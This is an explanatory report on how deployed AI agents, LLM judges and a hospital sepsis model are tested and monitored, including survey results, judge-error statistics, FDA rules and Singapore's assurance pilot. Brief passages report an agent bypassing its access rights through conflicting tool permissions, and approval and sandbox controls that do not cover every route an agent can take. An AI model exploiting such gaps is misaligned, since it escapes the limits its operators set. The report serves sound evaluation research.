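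Business customers have less control. A company that had fixed its product to a particular version of Sonnet 4 would still have received the faulty answers, because the servers changed under the same model name. A rollback also cannot undo what a faulty version has already done. It could not reverse what people did that weekend on GPT-4o's encouragement, and any bad code that Claude Code wrote in early April stayed in its users' projects after Anthropic had fixed the bug.

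## How teams test the AI agents they have put to work

Companies that build agents on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models rarely explain in public how they test them, so most of what outsiders know comes from interviews and surveys. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on 20 in-depth interviews and an online survey, both conducted between April and November 2025. The interviews covered 14 systems in full production and six in pilot use. The systems did work such as preparing insurance approvals, diagnosing server incidents and answering employees' questions.

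The survey drew 306 responses, 86 of them about systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so findings are often based on far fewer than 86 answers. Sixty people said how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, and only 31 said how they evaluate the agent.

### Who or what checks the answers

Of those 31 respondents, 74% (23 people) used human checking, 52% used a model judge (a language model that scores the agent's outputs) and 42% used fixed rules. They could choose several methods, and 39% combined a model judge with human checking. The paper's abstract says that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but choosing a method from a list doesn't show that a team depends primarily on it. Even if the 31 respondents were a random sample, the true share using human checking could be between about 59% and 90%.

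During development, human experts judge which of an agent's trial answers are right. In live use, a person approves each proposal before it takes effect, as when an agent suggests a server repair and an engineer carries it out. Approval checks every output, but its reliability depends on the reviewer. If 10% of an agent's proposals are wrong and reviewers catch four out of five errors, 2% of all proposals still go through with an error. Unless the team records what reviewers reject, it won't know how often the agent is wrong.

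Teams rely on people largely because they lack a quick test oracle, meaning a way to tell whether an output is correct. Developers can check a coding agent's work by compiling it and running its tests, but one interviewed team, whose agent handles insurance approvals, finds out about some mistakes only when they cause a financial loss or a delay for a patient.

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no formal benchmark set, which Pan and colleagues define as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied instead on A/B tests, users' comments and monitoring. Of the other five, one wrote its set from scratch with expert labels, and four adapted existing material such as logs and support tickets. One obstacle was time, since two teams needed months to collect and label data. Another was that some suppliers adapt their agent to each client's tools and dialogue, so a set made for one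 client does not suit the next.

An earlier interview study, *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), found even less automation. Of the 19 practitioners interviewed between February and May 2025, 17 collected feedback from users, 15 worked with experts, 12 began with informal "vibe checks", and three used models as judges. Several doubted that thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings were much use. A participant who worked on legal research said that such a rating cannot show which of many possible errors occurred. Another, who worked on voice controls for cars, had seen engineers call a response a bug when the user was delighted with it.

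That study's title refers to teams that had results but could not use them to fix the product. They knew that answers were bad, but not whether the prompt, the document search or the model had caused the problem. One participant avoided part of this difficulty by listing the outcomes the team did not want, turning each into a requirement and linking every test to a requirement. A failed test then at least showed which requirement the product had not met.

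### Limits on what an agent can do

A team that cannot measure how often its agent makes mistakes can still limit the damage by having a person review the work early. Errors build up from step to step, so early review leaves less to undo. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 68% of the 60 respondents said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five.

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also used fixed workflows. The insurance agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It can decide how to do each step but cannot change the order or set itself another goal. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox where mistakes cannot reach live systems.

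Six teams gave their agents read-only access. For example, one agent diagnoses server incidents and writes a bug report and a plan, and an engineer decides what to do. Three teams used sandboxes or simulations. One of these teams has an agent that converts old code and tests its changes on a mirrored copy. The changes are merged into the real code only after automated checks pass. Another team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but found that the agent could bypass them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

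Prototypes and research systems in the same survey tended to run for more steps than deployed ones, which fits the teams' account that they cut autonomy to gain reliability. But the survey did not track individual systems over time, so it is also possible that the more ambitious agents never reached production.

These limits reduce the harm errors cause, but not how often they happen. A read-only agent can still send an engineer to the wrong server. The limits also need testing, and such tests seem to be scarce. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 popular open-source agent projects in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*. In 152 of them, an agent had several routes to similar powers, such as a command line, a browser and plug-ins. Of those 152 projects, 93% had some form of approval or authorisation control and 70% had sandboxing or other isolation.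 Yet developers did not always apply a control to every equivalent route, and few tests covered attacks, boundary cases or failures that develop over several steps.

The shop using the refund assistant might require approval for any refund above £100 made through the payment tool, but forget that the assistant can also edit the price on an order. A test of the approval button would pass without revealing this gap. Dai and colleagues read code and documents but did not run the agents, so their study shows which safeguards developers wrote, not how well those safeguards work.

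Some teams also limit changes to their agents. One interviewed team runs old models alongside new ones because its prompts, workflow code and evaluations had come to depend on the old models' behaviour, and a more capable model could break them. This gives the team time to test the replacement, but only until the supplier retires the old model.

### Building a test set from real use

Pan and colleagues found that teams in human resources, infrastructure and data analysis had arrived at much the same routine. They start with a small set of expert-approved answers, often called a golden set, and add to it from real use. Some also use a model as a judge to sort the live answers. For the refund assistant, the combined routine works as follows.

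First, staff who know the refund policy write perhaps 100 questions and agree on the answers. Because many wordings are acceptable, each entry lists what a reply must contain, such as the correct amount, and what it must not promise. People other than engineers can contribute. 8th Light's *Production is the New Prototype* (2026) reports that compliance staff at the US financial company Chime now help write the evaluations. Previously, they gave their rules at the start of a project and approved or blocked the product at the end.

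The team then collects real conversations, since the questions that staff invent differ from those that customers ask. The ride-hailing company Lyft learned this when its agent performed poorly after launch. The simulated users in its tests had been patient, polite and detailed, while real riders were impatient and replied in a word or two. Lyft then trained a model on riders' words to simulate customers, which made the tests harder and brought their results closer to live performance.

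The team then scores the agent's replies. A program can check the refund amount against the order, and a model judge can assess the rest of the reply and output a confidence level for its assessment. Experts review all the low-confidence replies and a random sample of the high-confidence ones, because high-confidence assessments can also be wrong. All the interviewed teams that used model judges paired them with human review, and at least two sorted replies in this way.

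The team has to weight the results to estimate an overall error rate. Suppose the judge gives uncertain verdicts on 200 of 1,000 replies, and experts read all 200 and find 60 wrong. They also read 80 of the other 800 and find four wrong, or 5%, which suggests about 40 errors among the 800. The estimated error rate is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. A team that divided the 64 errors found by the 280 replies read would report 23%.

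Finally, the team adds the confirmed failures, with correct answers, to the golden set and uses the set as its regression suite. As the set fills with hard cases, the assistant's score on it may fall even while its service to customers improves, so the team needs a separate random sample of live conversations to estimate how well the assistant serves customers.

### How a judge's mistakes distort the pass rate

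To check a judge, people label a batch of answers as right or wrong without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the team compares the labels with the verdicts. The overall rate of agreement is a poor measure, because if 90% of the answers are right, a judge that passes everything agrees with the human labels 90% of the time but catches none of the wrong ones. The team needs two figures: the share of right answers that the judge passes (r) and the share of wrong answers that it passes (w).

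Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how these figures affect a score. If a is the true share of right answers, the pass rate that the judge reports will on average be

m = a × r + (1 − a) × w

In their example, a judge passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, the judge passes 81% of all replies correctly and 3% by mistake, for a pass rate of 84%. If the assistant is right only 60% of the time, the pass rate is 66%. With this judge, the pass rate is too low for assistants that are right more than 75% of the time and too high for those that are right less often, because the two kinds of error cancel out at 75%.

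It also makes changes look smaller. The judge multiplies every true difference by r − w, here 0.6, so the 30-point difference between those two assistants appears as 18 points. A fall from 90% to 88% appears as a fall from 84% to 82.8%. Detecting that fall takes about 15,000 runs per version instead of 3,800, according to the formula used earlier for small declines.

A team that knows r and w can undo the distortion on average by solving the equation for a:

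a = (m − w) / (r − w)

With a reported 84%, this gives (0.84 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 90%. But the team can only estimate r and w. If people label 100 right and 100 wrong answers to estimate them, and the judge then scores an unlimited number of replies, Lee and colleagues' formula for the margin of error still gives a 95% range of about 82% to 100% for the true rate. If the same people instead labelled 200 randomly chosen replies and the team ignored the judge, the range would be about 86% to 94%.

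Scoring many replies with an automated judge does not necessarily give a better estimate than a modest amount of human labelling. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot replies. None of the judges' corrected scores gave a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, one judge's scores did. A judge that measures pass rates poorly can still help decide which replies an expert should read first.

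The correction also assumes that r and w stay the same, but a new model can change them. Suppose a new version of the refund assistant is right only 85% of the time, but its wrong answers are more fluent and the judge now passes half of them. The reported rate is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5, which is again 84%, so a team that reuses its old correction will wrongly conclude that accuracy has not changed.

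Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such differences in real data. A judge based on the model Gemma 4 31B marked two smaller models' answers to exam questions. The value of r − w, which would be zero for a useless judge, was about 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other in mathematics, but 0.18 and 0.53 in biology. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models in biology, the comparison confidently favoured the less accurate model. A team therefore needs fresh human labels when it changes the model under test, even if it keeps the same judge.

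Human labels are also the main protection when a judge and an agent share blind spots. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed an engineer whose team uses a model to find badly labelled training data for cars. The model finds errors on a scale people could not manage, but it was trained on the same kind of labels, so it can miss mistakes common to both sets. People also disagree and make mistakes, and Lee and colleagues' method treats their agreed verdict as the truth.

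### How typical these teams are

Smaller companies seem to test less systematically. For *AlphaEval* (2026), Lu, Xu and colleagues surveyed 27 AI product companies affiliated with a start-up accelerator, out of 50 invited, between December 2025 and January 2026. Only three had structured test sets with automated pipelines. Nine relied on a few golden samples that staff inspected by hand, and seven had no explicit criteria. At 19 of the companies, developers did the testing as a side task. After a change to the model or prompt, 17 had low confidence that the new version was better.

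The 11.1% counts only the companies that chose automated test sets as their level on a maturity scale. Another six companies (22.2%) chose the level above, A/B testing whose results feed back into development. Some or all of those six probably had automated test sets too, so the true share may be as high as a third. Lu and colleagues also offer their own method for building evaluations, which gives them a reason to stress the need for one.

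Results from a benchmark of 94 tasks from seven companies support testing the whole product rather than the model alone. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64 out of 100 when it ran in Claude Code and 53 in OpenAI's Codex. A company that chose its model from a public ranking would have missed this 11-point difference, which was due to the software around the model.

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a larger survey with 1,340 responses from late November and early December 2025, had more favourable results. Of its respondents, 52.4% said they ran evaluations on test sets before release and 37.3% said they evaluated live performance. Human review (59.8%) was again slightly more common than model judges (53.3%). Even among those with agents in production, 22.8% did no evaluation. LangChain sells tools for building and evaluating agents, and 63% of its respondents worked in technology, so the survey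 probably overstates how much companies in general test.

In that survey, 89% of respondents could observe what their agents do, far more than evaluated them. A record of every step helps explain a failure once someone has noticed it, but research on older machine-learning systems suggests that teams find it hard to keep watching for failures. For *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, 70% of whom had met problems in live systems. Many still monitored by hand. Respondents found alert thresholds hard to set and grew tired of alerts. Naveed and colleagues also summarise two earlier interview studies, with 18 and 13 practitioners, which found similar trouble with investigating alerts, tracing rare errors and trusting tools that detect drift.

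None of these surveys can establish what share of all companies test their agents well. Pan and colleagues recruited people who build agents through their own contacts and events, and firms with embarrassing failures had little reason to volunteer. They present their figures as evidence of how leading teams work rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The surveys also define testing differently. A team with 30 questions in a spreadsheet might tell LangChain that it uses a test set but tell an interviewer that it has no formal benchmark.

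The findings are also about a year old, and practice may have changed since. In Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), another vendor's survey, 70% of regulated companies said they changed the models and software behind their agents at least every three months. If that is typical, many systems in Pan and colleagues' study have since changed several times, though the reasons for human review may still apply.

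Newer research covers narrower groups. Dai and colleagues selected their projects in May 2026, so the shortage of tests for attacks and multi-step failures is a recent finding, at least for open-source software. Gopinath and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations between April and June 2026, mostly in the car and telecoms industries. These practitioners also still insisted on human checks. Three raised a newer problem with the memory that agents build up as they work. One described a coding agent that behaved strangely because its memory had become corrupted, until someone cleared the memory and reloaded the code. No one in the participants' organisations was responsible for checking agents' memory, and a test that starts each run with an empty memory would not reveal the fault.

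## A sepsis warning system in hospitals

Hospitals can often check a prediction against what later happens to the patient, so they tend to have a better test oracle than teams that build agents, but a supplier's test result may still not hold in the hospital that buys the system. The Epic Sepsis Model is an unusually well-documented example. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals, released it in 2018 to give early warning of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality.

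The model uses data from the patient's record to produce a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The hospital picks a threshold, and the system alerts a nurse or doctor when a score reaches it.

### The Michigan test of 2021

In June 2021 a team at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, published a test of the model on patients treated there. The sample included 27,697 patients who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

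The team measured discrimination, which is how well the scores separate patients who develop sepsis from those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic's fact sheet gave the model an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, but the Michigan team measured 0.63.

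The model was also poorly calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks did not match how often patients developed sepsis. With a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% develop sepsis. A model that predicted twice every patient's true risk would still rank patients in the correct order, but a doctor who relied on its percentages would treat too many of them.

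With the alert threshold at a score of 6, the model's sensitivity was 33%, meaning that it flagged a third of the patients with sepsis and missed the rest. By Dutta and colleagues' account, only 12% of the alerts were correct. That figure follows from three others. Suppose that 7% of patients have sepsis, that sensitivity is 33%, and that specificity, the share of patients without sepsis who correctly trigger no alert, is 83%. Of 1,000 patients, 70 have sepsis and the model flags 23 of them. Of the 930 others, it wrongly flags 17%, or 158. Staff receive alerts about 181 patients, and 23 of those alerts, about one in eight, are correct. As a formula:

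share of correct alerts = (prevalence × sensitivity) / [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

False alarms far outnumber correct alerts despite a specificity of 83%, because there are 13 patients without sepsis for every one with it. If specificity rose to 95% and nothing else changed, one alert in three would be correct. The number of alerts that staff must deal with is called the alert burden. A heavy burden takes time from other patients and leads staff to ignore alerts, including correct ones.

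### Why Epic's figure was higher

One of the Michigan researchers said in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researcher called imprecise. Billing codes record that a patient had sepsis but are a poor guide to when it began, so a test against them can credit the model for a high score that came after doctors had started treatment. A later study by Cull and colleagues, which also identified sepsis by diagnosis codes, found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

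The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so part of the model's apparent accuracy came from the doctor's judgment. Kamran and colleagues tested this in 2024 by counting only scores from before treatment began. The AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than random guessing.

Hospitals also differ in their patients, and the model did worse where more of them had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. TechTarget reports that the sepsis model averaged 0.65 in a Northwell Health review of 22 outside validations of Epic's prediction tools.

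Some models perform well outside the health system that developed them, but a buyer cannot tell in advance whether its model will. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, which Duke Health developed, on 205,005 emergency department visits at another health system and found AUROCs between 0.906 and 0.960.

### The second version

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It replaced the original regression formula, which had fixed weights, with a combination of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Epic trained it on a clinical definition called Sepsis-3, which requires both a suspected infection and organ damage. Hospitals can retrain the model on their own records.

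*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version in 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Andrew Wong also led the 2021 study. Both versions scored the same patients, and the new one did better at every site and every threshold. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The table gives the new version's results when each site sets its threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

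| Health system | AUROC | Threshold score | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases left out for lack of a reliable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

One hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Better discrimination also does not guarantee better alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

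The last column matters because Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available. The researchers therefore left out patients who met the definition of sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. Counting Michigan's excluded patients as missed would lower the share of cases the model caught there from 60% to about 42%.

The alert burden was still high. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site, to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. All four hospital systems had retrained the model locally, so the study gives no evidence about how well the model works without retraining.

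Dutta and colleagues tested the new version at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, on 198,494 visits between March and August 2024. The overall AUROC was 0.89, slightly above Epic's own figures. But in 68% of these visits the patient went home from the emergency department, and few of those patients had sepsis, so the model could easily rank most of them low. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. A supplier can therefore report a higher figure by including more patients who are easy to classify.

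The result also depended on the definition of sepsis. The same scores had an AUROC of 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. Experts still disagree about which definition the system should be tested against.

The system was best calibrated against the Sepsis-3 definition, but its predicted risk still differed from the observed risk by about five percentage points on average. That is a large error when only 2.9% of patients had sepsis. No more than half the alerts were correct at any threshold.

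Neither study measured whether the alerts saved lives. Cull and colleagues had found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts from the Epic model. Dutta and colleagues doubt that result because greater attention to sepsis may have led staff to record more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if care did not improve.

### Drift and feedback

A model that passes a local test can still get worse. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because patients, treatments and ways of recording data change.

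A change in the mix of patients can reduce the share of alerts that are correct, even if the model ranks people as well as before. In the earlier example, if the share of patients with sepsis fell from 7% to 3.5% while sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, one alert in 15 would be correct instead of one in eight. If a hospital starts to code mild infections as sepsis, the model will seem to miss more cases even though the patients are no different. Changes in treatment can also affect the model's inputs. For example, if doctors begin to give antibiotics to more patients as a precaution, an antibiotic order becomes weaker evidence of sepsis.

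The model's alerts can also change the outcomes used to measure its accuracy. Suppose it flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors treat them all and prevent sepsis in 20. The records then show 20 correct alerts and 80 false ones, so the share of correct alerts appears to be 20% rather than 40%, because treatment prevented the other 20 cases. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) calls such treatments confounding medical interventions. Retraining the model on these records could make it underestimate the risk to patients with the same warning signs.

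Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. Under the Sepsis-3 criteria that Wong and colleagues used, an infection counts as suspected only if staff order both a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts both orders for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason, the patient is recorded as a sepsis case and the alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found that sepsis rates did not change after the new version was introduced. That is only partly reassuring, because all four sites were already using alerts from the old version, which could have had the same effect.

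One possible remedy is to predict what would happen to a patient under a stated treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes how developers can do this, ideally with data from randomised trials. They can also use ordinary records if they adjust for differences between treated and untreated patients. The adjustment works only if the records show why doctors treated some patients and not others.

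### From local validation to withdrawal

Local validation means testing a model on the hospital's own patients before anyone relies on it. The hospital chooses a definition of sepsis, then runs the model on past records and counts only the scores that came before treatment. If it retrains the model, it needs to test it on patients who weren't in the training data. Mass General Brigham trained its version on about 250,000 visits from early 2023 and tested it on visits from 2024.

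The next step is silent running, in which the model scores current patients but staff do not see the scores. Mass General Brigham did this for more than five months. Silent running shows whether the model works with live data, some of which may arrive late or not at all, and how many alerts each threshold would produce. At a threshold of 9, the model would have caught 82% of sepsis cases but flagged 21% of all visits, and about one alert in nine would have been correct. Because nobody acts on the scores, they cannot alter patients' outcomes, but the hospital also cannot learn whether staff would respond to the alerts or whether patients would benefit.

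Small hospitals will find it hard to measure the system's sensitivity precisely. To measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 370 patients with sepsis. If 3% of visits involve sepsis, it needs data from about 12,300 visits, which would take a hospital with 10,000 visits a year about 15 months to collect.

Once alerts go live, the hospital can reduce their number by suppressing repeats. Wong and colleagues simulated silencing further alerts about a patient for eight hours. This greatly reduced the total, but most of the remaining alerts were false. They suggest that a nurse check the patient at the bedside before the team acts.

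Staff then need to keep monitoring the model. They can plot a measure such as the weekly share of correct alerts on a control chart and investigate when it crosses set limits. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) points out that control charts come from manufacturing, where data are more uniform, and that some medical outcomes take months to appear. It suggests tracking an earlier outcome as a warning, such as survival to five days for a model that predicts survival to 30 days. Dutta and colleagues checked discrimination every week and detected no drift, but they watched for less than six months, which is too short to rule out slow drift. They also had about 240 sepsis cases a week, and a small hospital would have too few for a weekly check.

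A hospital also needs to decide beforehand which results would lead it to switch the model off, and what staff would use instead. Withdrawing a model is difficult once care depends on it, which is why Wong and colleagues could not run both versions silently side by side. Health care organisations have also kept using the original despite its poor published results. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used it, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version.

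### How many hospitals test their models

Paige Nong and colleagues estimated in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 61% of US hospitals with predictive models had used their own data to test them for accuracy, and 44% had done so for bias. Hospitals with more money and expertise were more likely to test, according to a summary from the University of Minnesota, where Nong works.

A newer federal analysis, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), reports higher figures. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, 82% had evaluated at least some models for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% evaluated or monitored models after introducing them.

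The apparent jump from 61% to 82% is mostly due to a difference in what was counted. The 82% is the share of users that had evaluated any of their models for accuracy in 2024, barely up from 80% in 2023. Chang and colleagues found that in 2023, 63% of users had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, which is close to Nong's results. By 2024 those shares had risen to 71% and 57%. After introducing their models, 58% monitored all or most of them.

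Hospitals reported these results themselves, and only about half of those invited in 2024 replied. The survey also does not show how good the tests were, since a comparison of 50 patient records and a six-month silent run could both count as an evaluation. Another 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had evaluated its models for accuracy, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer.

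In 74% of hospitals, more than one group was accountable for evaluation, most often a special committee or department heads. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where separate risk teams and internal auditors check models. But the groups within a hospital are not necessarily independent of the people who chose the model.

### What the FDA reviews

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, including some software. US law exempts software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, must offer recommendations to a health professional without directing the decision, and must let that professional independently check the basis for the recommendations. The FDA reissued its guidance on these conditions in January 2026.

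Under that guidance, software that analyses patient information to detect sepsis and raise an alert is a device, because an alert is a specific output and someone facing an emergency has too little time to check the reasoning behind it. The FDA also warns of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which grows when they have to act quickly. The guidance is not binding and does not mention Epic's model. At least one sepsis tool other than Epic's has FDA authorisation.

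Many other hospital tools fall outside the FDA's review, including drug-interaction warnings, screening reminders and lists of treatments drawn from clinical guidelines, if staff can check the basis for them. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its requirements for some software that gives a single recommendation. A tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can qualify, but one that predicts an event within the next 24 hours cannot. The 2026 guidance also dropped a 2022 statement that any disease risk score counts as a specific output, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*.

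FDA slides explain that administrative software is exempt under a separate part of the law. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were also less likely to test models locally when using them for billing or outpatient follow-up than when using them to predict inpatients' risks. The researchers suggested that hospitals may wrongly see administrative uses as less risky, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Yet billing was the fastest-growing use in Chang and colleagues' survey, rising from 36% to 61% of users in a year.

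For AI that does count as a device, retraining can require a new submission to the FDA if it changes the device significantly. A supplier can get specified changes approved in advance by including a predetermined change control plan in its original application, and can then make those changes without applying again. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates the final guidance to 18 August 2025 and an earlier version to December 2024.

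A plan for a sepsis model might allow retraining every year on each hospital's records. It could require a test on at least 400 later sepsis cases, set minimum values for sensitivity and the share of alerts that are correct, and keep the old version in place if the new one failed. Extending the model to children would need a new submission unless the plan already covered it. Such a plan works like release criteria agreed with a regulator in advance. Each hospital would still need to validate the model locally, because the supplier's tests may not reflect its patients. The plan also does not cover a decline in the performance of an unchanged model.

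The rules are still changing. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency plans to finalise broader guidance on AI-enabled devices over the coming year. *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* (RAPS) reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, so that these models are neither unregulated nor subject to the rules for commercial devices. How regulators treat in-house models matters to many hospitals, since half of those using predictive AI in 2024 had developed at least some of it themselves.

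## Singapore's pilot of outside testing for working AI applications

A hospital that buys a sepsis model can validate it on its own patients, but an organisation can also hire an outside tester, who has less stake in a good result and may have seen similar systems fail elsewhere. In February 2025 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, started the Global AI Assurance Pilot to learn how such outside testing works in practice. The pilot matched 17 organisations that used or sold generative AI applications, which produce text or code, with 16 specialist testing firms.

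About half of these 33 organisations came from Singapore and the rest from eight other places, including France, Taiwan and the United States, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). They covered about ten industries, among them banking, health care and technology. Sixteen of the 17 applications were live, though seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users. Twelve served an organisation's own staff and five served customers or the public. A person was part of the workflow in 12 of the 17 applications.

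Each application had to be live or on its way to launch. The tests had to cover the whole application, not just the model inside it, and someone other than the application's builder or user had to run them. Checks of paperwork and procedures did not count. The organisers did not ask for the test results because they wanted to learn how companies select and run tests.

### From a business risk to a test

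The companies deploying the applications decided which risks mattered. Standard Chartered, a bank, and the consultancy PwC started with a long list of generative AI risks and rated each one for a tool that drafts emails to wealthy clients. Changi Airport started with what could harm its passengers or its reputation. The AI Verify Foundation found that the airport's approach was often faster, but a company that uses it may later have to justify leaving out some risks.

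The choice of risks to test was very specific to each application. Fourtitude, which supplies a customer-service chatbot to Malaysian public bodies and utilities, worried about offending religious, cultural and racial sensitivities. The main concern for the bank's email tool was the rules on investment advice. The pilot was mostly about product quality, since the foundation's tally lists inaccuracy as a risk for 15 applications, harmful content and breaches of application-specific rules for nine each, unfair bias for five and security for only three.

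After choosing a risk, each pair needed a metric, test data and a way to score the outputs. Only five pairs used standard benchmarks, which can test for toxic language but contain no questions about a company's own documents. Ten simulated unusual situations, nine used data specific to the application and seven tried red teaming. Most used both AI models and human reviewers to score the outputs. Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. A typical pair ran a few hundred test cases, and many took 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks.

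### Colonoscopy reports at Changi General Hospital

Changi General Hospital, a public hospital in Singapore, built an application that reads colonoscopy reports and laboratory reports on tissue samples. A language model extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps (growths that can become cancerous), and recommends when the patient should have the next examination under US guidelines. A mistake could delay that examination by years. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), the hospital hoped to expand the application without a person checking every summary, so it needed an automatic score it could trust.

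The application's summaries had been rated with an off-the-shelf quality score. Such a score may give every claim equal weight, so a summary that is right about everything except the number of polyps can score well and still be useless. SoftServe, the consultancy that tested the application, split the task into steps. Medical experts supplied the correct facts and recommendations for about 100 anonymised past reports, and SoftServe compared the application's facts and recommendations with theirs in separate tests. It also turned the guidelines into a program to check whether a recommendation followed from the facts the application had extracted. Another check looked for contradictions, such as a report with no adenomas (a type of polyp) but a size for the largest one.

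The scores are confidential, but SoftServe disclosed that the application sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. This can happen when several criteria lead to the same recommendation. Suppose the guidelines call for an early examination if a patient has at least five polyps or any large one. If the application overlooks the size of a large polyp in a patient with six polyps, its recommendation is still correct. The same mistake in a patient with two polyps would delay the next examination. A tester who checked only the recommendations would count the first case as a success, and might have no case like the second in the sample.

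The stepwise tests also exposed gaps in the test oracle, since SoftServe's program did not cover some unusual cases. SoftServe also reported that extracting one fact at a time seemed much more accurate than extracting all eight together, but the one-at-a-time method had helped to prepare the reference answers, so the comparison favoured that method.

The sample was too small to justify removing human checks. By the 3/n rule, the true error rate could have been as high as 3% even if all 100 recommendations had been right. SoftServe mentioned 1,000 examples as a possible target for later work, which would lower that limit to 0.3% if none failed. The pilot test took about 30 hours of staff time, and the hospital found it hard to get more labels from busy experts.

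### Attacks and ordinary questions at Changi Airport

Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, answers questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. The airport wanted it to avoid harmful or invented answers without refusing reasonable questions. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes how two testing firms divided the work.

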